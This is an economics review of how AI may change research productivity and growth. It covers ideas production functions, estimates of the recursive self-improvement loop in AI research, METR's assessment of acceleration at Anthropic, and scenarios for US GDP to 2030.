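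Growth is roughly the number of successes per year multiplied by the average gain from each. If two discoveries a year each add 2 percent to knowledge, growth is about 4 percent. If automation raises the number to three but firms choose projects that each add only 1 percent, growth falls to about 3 percent.

Bazzichi and colleagues simulate two economies. In the first, firms become less ambitious once AI does about 80 percent of research tasks, but growth keeps rising because discoveries are so frequent. In the second, distant combinations bring larger gains and open up more opportunities, and new firms can enter research more easily. In this economy, ambition peaks when AI does about 25 percent of tasks, and growth peaks at about 70 percent.

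The modellers chose these values to illustrate what could happen, so the 70 percent is not an estimate of any real threshold. Their main model also assumes that AI never gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, which seems unlikely. Their finding that firms are too cautious is more general. With the number of research firms held fixed, it holds whenever a typical discovery raises the stock of knowledge by less than about 170 percent, which is true of almost any real discovery. One remedy they discuss is longer protection for inventors.

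### What AI has done to research output so far

Papers are the easiest research output to count. Kusumegi and colleagues examined 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), they found that scientists who started using AI posted 36 to 60 percent more preprints, depending on the archive.

Much of this increase may come from how the study identifies AI users. It counts scientists as users from the first paper in which software detects AI-written text. Scientists who are already writing more papers have more chances to be detected, so they are more likely to count as users. Simulations in the study produced similar increases even when AI had no effect.

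Another comparison, by Hao and colleagues in *Nature*, covers papers in the natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Bazzichi and colleagues report its findings that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers as those who do not, but that the range of topics they study is 4.63 percent narrower. The threefold difference surely exaggerates AI's effect, since scientists with more money and larger teams are probably also more likely to use it. The narrowing suggests that AI attracts researchers to subjects with plenty of data.

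By supplying missing data, AI can also draw researchers into areas they had neglected. Hill and Stein, whom Bazzichi and colleagues also cite, studied AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, relative to those whose structure was already known.

In industrial research, the clearest results come from drug companies. Studies by Lou and Wu and by Tranchero found that AI speeds up drug discovery, mostly for drugs of medium novelty. Firms with deep knowledge of the field benefit most because they can recognise false leads. This fits the weak-link view, since AI is worth more to a firm that is already good at the tasks AI does badly.

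In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists and analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week, and that they spent most of that time on more research. Saving 7 hours in a 40-hour week would allow about 20 percent more research if every stage sped up equally.

AI does not speed up every stage of research equally. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists surveyed had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* notes that AI helps less in the laboratory. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academics, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT.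 The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) describes a model by Grafström in which AI removes some tasks but creates others, such as verifying its output, so researchers may end up working more. Google and OpenAI employees led the two studies of AI use, which measured time and messages rather than discoveries.

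Mathematics may be changing faster than these averages suggest, because it needs no laboratory. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the share of mathematics preprints disclosing substantial use of AI rose from about 1 percent in March 2026 to 14 percent in August. Some of the rise may be due to mathematicians becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI.

#### From a twofold to a fifteenfold increase

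The largest recent estimates concern what AI could do. For Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Johannes Hermle, Benjamin Jones and colleagues analysed 207,000 research sessions with Claude, the company's AI system. Jones, who also co-wrote the Aghion paper, had proposed a framework for such estimates in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks limit research as a whole.

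The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), in *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告*, gives the main figures from an Anthropic report. If researchers made full use of what AI can already do, AI would automate 27 to 52 percent of the hours that a new study requires, with a median of 38 percent. Research output would rise to 2.02 times its present level in statistics and 1.96 times in computer science.

A simple calculation gives a similar result. If AI does 52 percent of the work and researchers use the saved time to do more studies, they can complete 1/0.48, or 2.1, times as many as before. At the median of 38 percent, they can complete 1.6 times as many.

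The higher estimates assume that AI does all research work that requires no physical activity. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports that output could then rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. These multiples imply that physical work takes up about 7 percent of researchers' time in the first two fields and 25 to 33 percent in the other two. In chemistry, people would still have to do the laboratory work, even with perfect AI, unless robots could do it.

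These hypothetical scenarios describe research output, not economic growth. If φ is as low as −2, the economy would gain much less than research output does. A permanent doubling of research output per scientist in every field would eventually make the stock of ideas only 26 percent larger, and a fifteenfold increase would make it about 2.5 times as large.

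## When AI speeds up its own improvement

Some scientists use AI to do research on AI itself. If AI helps them build a better system, that system can help them more with the next one. Such loops are common in technology. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which run the tools engineers use to design better chips. Progress in AI will keep speeding up by itself only if the loop is strong enough, and economists have recently begun to estimate its strength.

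### How strong the loop has to be

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ideas production function, but A now stands for algorithmic efficiency. A rises when developers find a way to train an equally good model with less computing power. By one measure, the time needed to train a language model as good as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means A grew about 2.5-fold a year.

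A affects the number of new improvements in two ways. The direct effect is φ, the returns to past ideas. But a higher A also makes AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find more improvements. Let u be the percentage by which capability, M, rises when A rises by 1 percent, and v the percentage by which new improvements rise when M rises by 1 percent. Multiplying the two gives the strength of the path through M, so a 1 percent rise in A raises the number of new improvements by φ + uv percent in total. The growth rate of A is that number divided by A, and it rises only if

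φ + uv > 1

Suppose φ is 0.5 and uv is 0.3. When A doubles, the number of new improvements rises by a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, so the growth rate of A falls by 13 percent. If uv is 0.6 instead, the factor is 2.14 and the growth rate rises by 7 percent. Cunningham and colleagues call this second case self-sustaining acceleration, because AI progress speeds up even though the number of researchers and computers is fixed.

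### Why the threshold is 15 percent

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, experiments and AI labour into a single quantity, research effort. Let e be the percentage by which research effort rises when M rises by 1 percent. The condition then becomes

[λ/(1−φ)] × e × u > 1

The first term is the return to research. It equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort, by the formula for semi-endogenous growth. A and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1.

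Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. Doubling the computing power used in training adds about 4.5 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency does the same. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15 percent, continuously compounded. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15 percent more productive.

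The estimated actual gain is about 9 percent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would give only about 4 percent per point. But the gain per point is probably rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

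A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up growth in algorithmic efficiency a great deal. At 9 percent per point, the loop's strength is 0.6, and in the long run efficiency grows 1/(1−0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as it would without the feedback. At a strength of 0.9, efficiency would grow ten times as fast. But this growth lasts only as long as outside inputs, such as staff and computing power, keep growing.

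The threshold itself is uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table keeps the other numbers fixed:

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | Small models, first stage of training | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | Largest models, first stage of training | 0.8 | 18% |
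| 3-fold (main estimate) | First stage of training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages, a higher estimate | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row, a gain of 9 percent per point is enough to pass the threshold. The calibration therefore does not rule out that the loop has passed it, although the central estimate is well below it.

### Full automation, acceleration and explosion

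The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. His idea combines three things that can happen separately: AI taking over all AI research, AI progress accelerating by itself, and capability becoming infinite in finite time.

Even if AI did all the research, progress might not accelerate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) models AI labour as computing power multiplied by A. If computing power is fixed, A increases at a rate proportional to A^(λ+φ), so its percentage growth rate rises only if λ + φ is above 1. If λ is 1 and φ is −1, A rises from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, and its growth rate falls from 100 percent to 50 to 33, because each further percentage gain in A gets harder to achieve faster than the AI workforce grows.

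Progress could also accelerate while people still do some of the work, if the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks fast enough. The growth rate could also keep rising without becoming infinite at any date, for example by doubling every five years, from 10 percent to 20 to 40. Ord shows that economists' usual equations leave out this case because they assume that new improvements are proportional to a power of A.

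Ord also points out that an explosion requires the time between generations of AI to approach zero. If one generation takes six months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number fit into a single year. But if training and testing always take at least a month, no more than twelve generations fit into a year, and capability stays finite however large each improvement is.

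Output can also explode without automated research, as in the automation model of Farboodi, Koh and Xia, where machines and data each increase the other.

AI that gets better at research may not get better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most jobs require. The self-improvement loop requires only the narrow ones. Epoch AI found a similar split when it examined an earlier speed-up in AI progress, around the time reasoning models appeared. Three measures centred on code and mathematics showed an acceleration, but a fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, did not.

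### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI labour

Many models of the loop measure AI labour in a single unit, so enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that by this logic enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power does on tasks AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform at all.

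Neither cheaper AI labour nor the automation of more tasks can raise research output without limit on its own. However cheap AI labour becomes, the tasks it cannot do still limit total research. Suppose instead that AI learns to do every task, but a laboratory with 100 researchers has only enough computing power to do the work of another 100. Its output cannot exceed that of 200 researchers, because the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

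Acceleration in the long run therefore requires two conditions:

- **Efficiency:** g_E / g_R > 1
- **Capability:** g_H / [(1−σ) g_R] > 1

Here g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research effort, and g_H is the rate at which the share of human-only tasks shrinks.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of AI laboratories about 2.4-fold. As continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, so the efficiency ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

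Capability is harder to measure because no public list records which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli infers from how long people took on METR's test tasks that each doubling removes 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. Counting only the part of the trend that comes from better software, and setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, to 0.61, gives a capability ratio of 3.45.

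This is the weakest step in the argument, because well-defined test tasks may not resemble laboratory work. Deciding which question to study, for example, may be difficult even if it takes little time. Still, if each doubling removed only 30 percent of the remaining work, near the low end of Tadepalli's range, the ratio would be about 1.4.

Tadepalli then draws all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The draws are more useful for showing that efficiency growth matters most. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, but 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth do.

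Tadepalli's results largely agree with those of Cunningham and colleagues, although they look more favourable to acceleration. Tadepalli's efficiency ratio of 1.07 measures nearly the same thing as their return to research of 1, and both suggest that a laboratory staffed almost entirely by AI would be close to the borderline for acceleration. The current gain of 9 percent per point is below the threshold because people still do much of the research, whereas Tadepalli's conditions describe what happens eventually if AI keeps taking over tasks.

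### What could hold the loop back

#### Human labour

Speeding up one part of AI research speeds up overall AI progress by much less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers at one leading company worked 1.6 times as fast, AI progress became only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The effect is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input into better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of progress.

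AI is also still weaker at larger projects. According to The Decoder, METR has found that AI agents often beat people on simple tasks with small budgets but fall behind as budgets grow and tasks get harder. But the gap in judgement may be closing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions about AI research, in which the company's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models from 2025.

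#### Computing power

Laboratories need computing power to run AI researchers, test their ideas in experiments, and train the next model. A shortage for any of these uses could weaken the self-improvement loop.

For running AI researchers, Cunningham and colleagues show how to estimate e from spending. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, e equals the share spent on AI labour multiplied by how much one index point improves that labour, which is probably between 0.15 and 0.3. An e of 15 percent per point would therefore require spending between half and all of the research budget on AI labour. Even 9 percent would require 30 to 60 percent of the budget, which is another reason to think that figure is too high. But spending on AI labour is rising fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold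 in six months. That share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 percent.

Experiments may be the tighter limit. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing power for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. If AI labour and experiments have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited AI labour alone can only double research effort. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so its 49 percent figure would probably be lower if it included them.

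Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that recent progress rules out the strongest version of this limit, because AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress and a shortage of experiments has not prevented this. The argument counts against a ceiling below a twofold speed-up, but not against a threefold or fourfold ceiling, which Davidson still considers plausible.

The size of training runs matters because some algorithmic improvements help only large models. Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithmic efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Computing power for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that growth stopped, algorithms would probably improve more slowly. An economic model that holds computing power fixed leaves out this effect.

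#### Data and uneven progress

Researchers disagree about how much apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. Beren Millidge argues that most of it does, whereas Ho and colleagues find that better algorithms mainly let models learn more from the same data. This matters because cleaning up existing text gives only a one-time gain. But AI may be able to design new practice problems for itself, which would make data part of the loop in which AI improves itself.

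AI could also speed up only some of the algorithms that a system depends on. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI reduces the computing power one of them needs to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress temporarily meets the condition for acceleration, then slows when the other process becomes the limit.

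### Loops through other technologies and the economy

In *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study networks in which progress in one technology helps research on another. In such a network, progress in a technology may accelerate even if it would not do so alone.

Suppose 1 percent better software raises the number of new improvements by 0.6 percent in software and 0.6 percent in chips, and better chips have the same two effects. Each technology's effect on itself is then 0.6, far below the threshold of 1 at which it would accelerate alone. But when both improve by 1 percent, new improvements in each rise by 1.2 percent, so both accelerate. In general, the strengths of all the links form a matrix, and progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is 1.2 in this example, is above 1.

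Better AI can also lead to further improvement by earning more money, which pays for more computing power and data. In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the strengths of the research loop and these economic loops must add up to more than 1.

If the research loop is at 0.6, the economic loops need to supply the other 0.4. More computing power for training could supply all of it if each index point raised an AI company's budget by about 6 percent. That is conceivable for a single company, since AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still provide much of the money. A whole economy would need 6 percent more output per index point, which is far larger than any effect so far.

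The economic loops are also slower because chips, power stations and data centres take time to build. Local opposition stopped at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers gives 1.4.

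METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that, on that guess, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration.

If that is right, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, more than half of the growth in capability comes from computing power. If that contribution stays the same, algorithmic progress must become about three times as fast for capability to grow 1.9 times as fast.

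Outsiders cannot check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Something other than AI assistance may explain the faster rise in public scores. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, about when developers started using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train models to reason. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that this speed-up appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's models had a speed-up of about the same size in late 2025, so it may be the same change arriving later. METR also thinks other causes probably contributed to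 the faster progress in late 2025.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, shows that the scores also fit a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. With so few models, the data cannot separate a jump from a steeper trend very well.

Even if AI caused most of the acceleration, a doubling of speed does not show that the loop has passed the threshold. The threshold concerns what would happen if staff and computing power stopped growing, and Anthropic's kept growing. A loop with a strength of 0.6, which is below the threshold, could produce a speed-up this large.

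The length of the speed-up is more informative. Suppose AI had doubled research effort in October 2025 and had not raised it further. With λ at 1, φ at 0 and other inputs tripling each year, algorithmic progress would at first be twice as fast, but it would fall halfway back to its old pace in under five months. After a year it would be only 20 percent faster than its old pace. A speed-up that lasted the whole year suggests that AI's contribution, or some other source of progress, kept increasing.

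Davidson similarly sees the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but weaker evidence that progress will then accelerate by itself. Lifland and colleagues now expect an AI system in 2027 that could replace all of a company's human researchers. Even with full automation, the loop could still slow down afterwards if its return to research is below 1.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

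*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses figures OpenAI published for 13 language models, tested on the company's own code. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is its average prediction error on text it has not seen. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

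The ratio is so high partly because the earlier progress was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mostly through later stages of training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149.

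AI assistance may have had little to do with the sudden improvement. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of computing power to spare. This would bend the curve sharply without any feedback from AI. If so, progress should slow again once OpenAI has caught up, whereas a strengthening feedback loop would keep the loss falling fast.

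A measurement problem could also explain part of the bend. Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend.

Capability indices do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. If so, a model with a much lower loss may gain less than expected on tests that allow a lot of reasoning.

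Kaplan (2026) has since published a loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and also stresses that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Neither company's curve separates the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power. OpenAI could help settle the question by publishing how much computing power it used to train each of the 13 models, and how much of the research was done by AI.

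## How fast AI could raise productivity

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) cites economists' estimates that AI will add between 0.12 and 3.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Some people at AI companies expect far more. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how much work AI can do, how quickly firms adopt and invest in it, how much the remaining work limits output, and how fast new ideas get harder to find.

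### From cheaper tasks to measured productivity

Economists usually measure productivity as output per hour of work. A new idea first raises total factor productivity (TFP), because the same capital and labour produce more. Output per hour then rises further as firms install more machines. If workers receive 60 percent of national income, a 1 percent rise in TFP eventually raises output per hour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7 percent.

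For small improvements, the rise in TFP is the cost saving on a task multiplied by the task's share of total spending. An OECD study that Bontadini and colleagues describe assumes that AI can help with roughly 30 percent of tasks, that firms will find it profitable to use for about 20 percent of those, and that costs there will fall by about 30 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a 1.8 percent rise in TFP, which adds 0.18 percentage points a year to growth if spread over ten years.

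Official statistics may miss part of the gain. Microsoft has charged $70 a year for a personal subscription to its office software since 2017, and in January 2025 it added AI features for another $30. If statisticians treat the $30 as a price rise, real output does not change, but if they treat it as payment for a better product, real output per subscriber rises by 43 percent. Bontadini and colleagues doubt that price collectors have worked out how to handle such cases.

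### A higher level or faster growth

Suppose AI makes the economy 10 percent more productive and firms take ten years to adopt it. Growth is about 1 percentage point higher in those years and then returns to its old rate. People stay 10 percent richer than they would have been without AI.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways that inventions have raised productivity. Light bulbs made workplaces safer and more productive, but the extra growth ended once every workplace had them. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because it kept improving and let firms redesign their factories. The compound microscope made research itself more productive.

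Baily and colleagues examined case studies, patents, company earnings calls and the topics people ask AI about. They conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. They think an invention like the microscope raises productivity growth for a sustained period by lowering the cost of research.

How long the higher growth lasts depends on φ, the returns to past ideas. Suppose AI permanently doubles the productivity of research, which raises TFP growth from 1 to 2 percent a year. If φ is 1, growth stays at 2 percent. If φ is −2.1, in line with Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy, growth falls back toward 1 percent, getting halfway there in about 13 years. So even a better method of research may raise only the level of income, not its long-run growth rate, although the rise takes much longer than one from a single invention such as the light bulb.

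Computers also made research more productive, yet US growth stayed at around 2 percent. Baily and colleagues accept that generative AI may be no more important than earlier information technology, whose effect is already included in that trend.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) suggest asking first how much richer people will be in 15 years, because small differences in growth rates compound into large differences in income. Doubling income in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year (2^(1/15) − 1).

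| Annual growth | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |

Growth is also unlikely to jump suddenly. If it starts at 2 percent and rises by the same amount each year, it has to pass 7 percent by the fifteenth year for income to double in those 15 years.

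### What AI has added so far

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew 0.8 percent a year from 2012 to 2017 and 2.0 percent a year from 2017 to 2024. Bontadini and colleagues estimate how much of this growth came from software, which they treat as a sign of AI's effect. They divide the economy into an upstream sector that produces knowledge, such as software and designs, and a downstream sector that uses it.

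Software contributes to growth through both its production and its use. The industries that produce it make up about 6 percent of the business economy, and their TFP grew by 5.6 percent a year after 2017, which added almost 0.4 points to overall growth. Software capital earns about 7 percent of business income, and software capital per hour of work grew by nearly 10 percent a year, which added almost 0.7 points. Together, production and use account for 1.0 of the 2.0 points of growth, up from 0.4 of the 0.8 points in the earlier period.

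Steam power added about 0.01 percentage points a year to British growth between 1760 and 1800. Steam engines were improving fast, but the industry was too small to raise overall growth much. Software already makes up a large share of the economy, so further improvements have a larger immediate effect.

Bontadini and colleagues conclude that AI is already visible in the productivity statistics, though they say a definitive answer needs more research. Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. They start the second period in 2017 because Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year. But ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so most of the period came before generative AI was in wide use. The figures also include ordinary software, such as payroll programs. US statisticians began adjusting cloud computing prices for quality in 2016,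 which may have raised measured productivity growth in the software industries just before the second period began.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses starting values that imply a much smaller estimate. It assumes that by mid-2026 AI affected 14 percent of the work in the US economy and that people used it for a tenth of that work. If AI makes people about 40 percent more productive at the tasks they use it for, it has raised TFP by about 0.3 percent in total, not per year.

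Some trials of AI show large gains. Baily and colleagues report that call-centre workers became 14 percent more productive with AI, and that programmers finished tasks almost 56 percent faster. But in a 2025 McKinsey survey, more than 80 percent of firms that used generative AI saw no tangible effect on overall earnings.

The AI industry is still small. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* reports an estimate that the industry produced about $250 billion in the United States in 2025, less than 1 percent of GDP. Adjusted for quality, its output was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year. That growth presumably reflects improvements in the AI a dollar buys, and customers' productivity need not rise as fast.

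### If the innovation sector keeps its lead

Bontadini and colleagues also estimate AI's long-run effect. They assume that it will speed up the production of all the knowledge that firms invest in, including research, design and marketing as well as software. If this upstream sector's TFP grows faster than the rest of the economy's, its products become steadily cheaper and firms use more of them. The extra growth in output per hour is

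share of upstream sector × productivity lead × (1 + 1/labour share)

where the lead is the extra TFP growth upstream. For the United States, they take a share of 15 percent, a lead of 2.5 points and a labour share of 60 percent. Production then adds 0.38 points a year and use adds 0.63, or 1 point in total. For Europe, they take a share of 10 percent and a lead of 1 point, which gives about 0.3 points.

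The 2.5-point lead probably overstates AI's effect. In software, the lead rose from 2.1 to 4.7 points between the two periods, and Bontadini and colleagues attribute this 2.6-point increase to AI. As support, they note that the prices of all knowledge investments fell by 2.5 percent a year relative to other prices. But that figure measures the sector's whole lead, including any part that existed before AI. If AI accounts for the same share of the sector's lead as it does in software, a little over half, the boost to US growth falls from 1 point to about 0.55 points.

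The extra growth also lasts only as long as the lead does. The method does not explain where the lead comes from, so it cannot show whether upstream ideas will get harder to find. With φ well below 1, the lead would shrink unless research inputs kept growing faster than before. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out scientific breakthroughs and any free benefit to firms from each other's new knowledge.

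### Three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute, a research group at the AI company Anthropic, published Korinek and colleagues' scenarios in September 2026. Anton Korinek is Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). His co-author Charles Jones is the Stanford economist whose estimates of φ appear throughout the earlier sections. Anthropic has an obvious interest in its products looking powerful, but the paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. Peter McCrory, another co-author at Anthropic, stresses in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that none of them is predetermined.

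The model divides jobs into cognitive ones, such as management, sales and office work, which make up 62 percent of employment, and all others, which AI does not affect directly. The paper's main assumptions and results for the start of 2030 are:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of all work | 4% | 12% | 30% |
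| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work that replaces people | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2 percent a year. In the substantial scenario, TFP rises by roughly 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or 3.2 percent, where 0.6 is the labour share and 0.45 is the 57 percent gain expressed as a continuously compounded rate.

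#### What separates the scenarios

AI raises TFP about 20 times as much in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, because it affects 2.5 times as much work, people use it for three times as large a share of that work, and the compounded gain on each task is 2.7 times as large. Adoption therefore contributes slightly more to the gap than either the amount of work AI can affect or the gain on each task. Korinek says in the Michigan Public report that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it, however capable it is.

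Adoption is also hard to measure. According to the AI Index, an annual report that Bontadini and colleagues cite, 78 percent of organisations used AI in 2024, but a Census Bureau survey that Korinek and colleagues use found that only 18 percent of US firms did in late 2025. Even firms that use AI apply it to few of their tasks, so the paper's starting value is 10 percent of the work that AI affects.

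The gain per task is just as uncertain. Korinek and colleagues base their starting values on trials and on firms that adopted AI early. A study of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI system, found a gain about four times as large, equivalent to doing the work five times as fast. In the substantial scenario, this larger gain would raise TFP by about 8 percent instead of 3 percent.

The share of AI's work that replaces people, rather than assisting them, has little effect on TFP but a large effect on GDP. In the substantial scenario, GDP is 8.3 percent higher than it would be without AI. By the paper's equations, it would be only about 4.6 percent higher if AI only assisted workers. Automation raises GDP more because firms invest more when machines take over work, and the displaced workers can do other jobs.

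The extreme scenario depends heavily on this investment, because it requires 56 percent more capital than there would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would supply less than they assume, but argue that much of the new capital is computing equipment, which a world market finances and builders can install within a year or two. If everyone found work, their equations would put GDP about 43 percent above its path without AI, or about 29 percent if investors responded only a third as strongly to higher returns. The paper's own figure is 32 percent, lower than 43 because unemployment reaches 12 percent.

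#### Why 15 percent growth would not last

In the extreme scenario, AI's share of all work rises from about 17 to 30 percent during 2029, which accounts for much of the 15 percent growth. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios end in 2030, but if their adoption curves continued, AI's share would reach about 51 percent by the start of 2032 and then level off, since it cannot exceed the 62 percent of work that is cognitive. Growth would then fall unless AI kept getting better at the work it already did or learned to do physical jobs.

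New ideas contribute very little by 2030. A bigger economy spends more on research, but in the extreme scenario the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. If research spending stayed that much higher, the stock would eventually be 10 percent larger.

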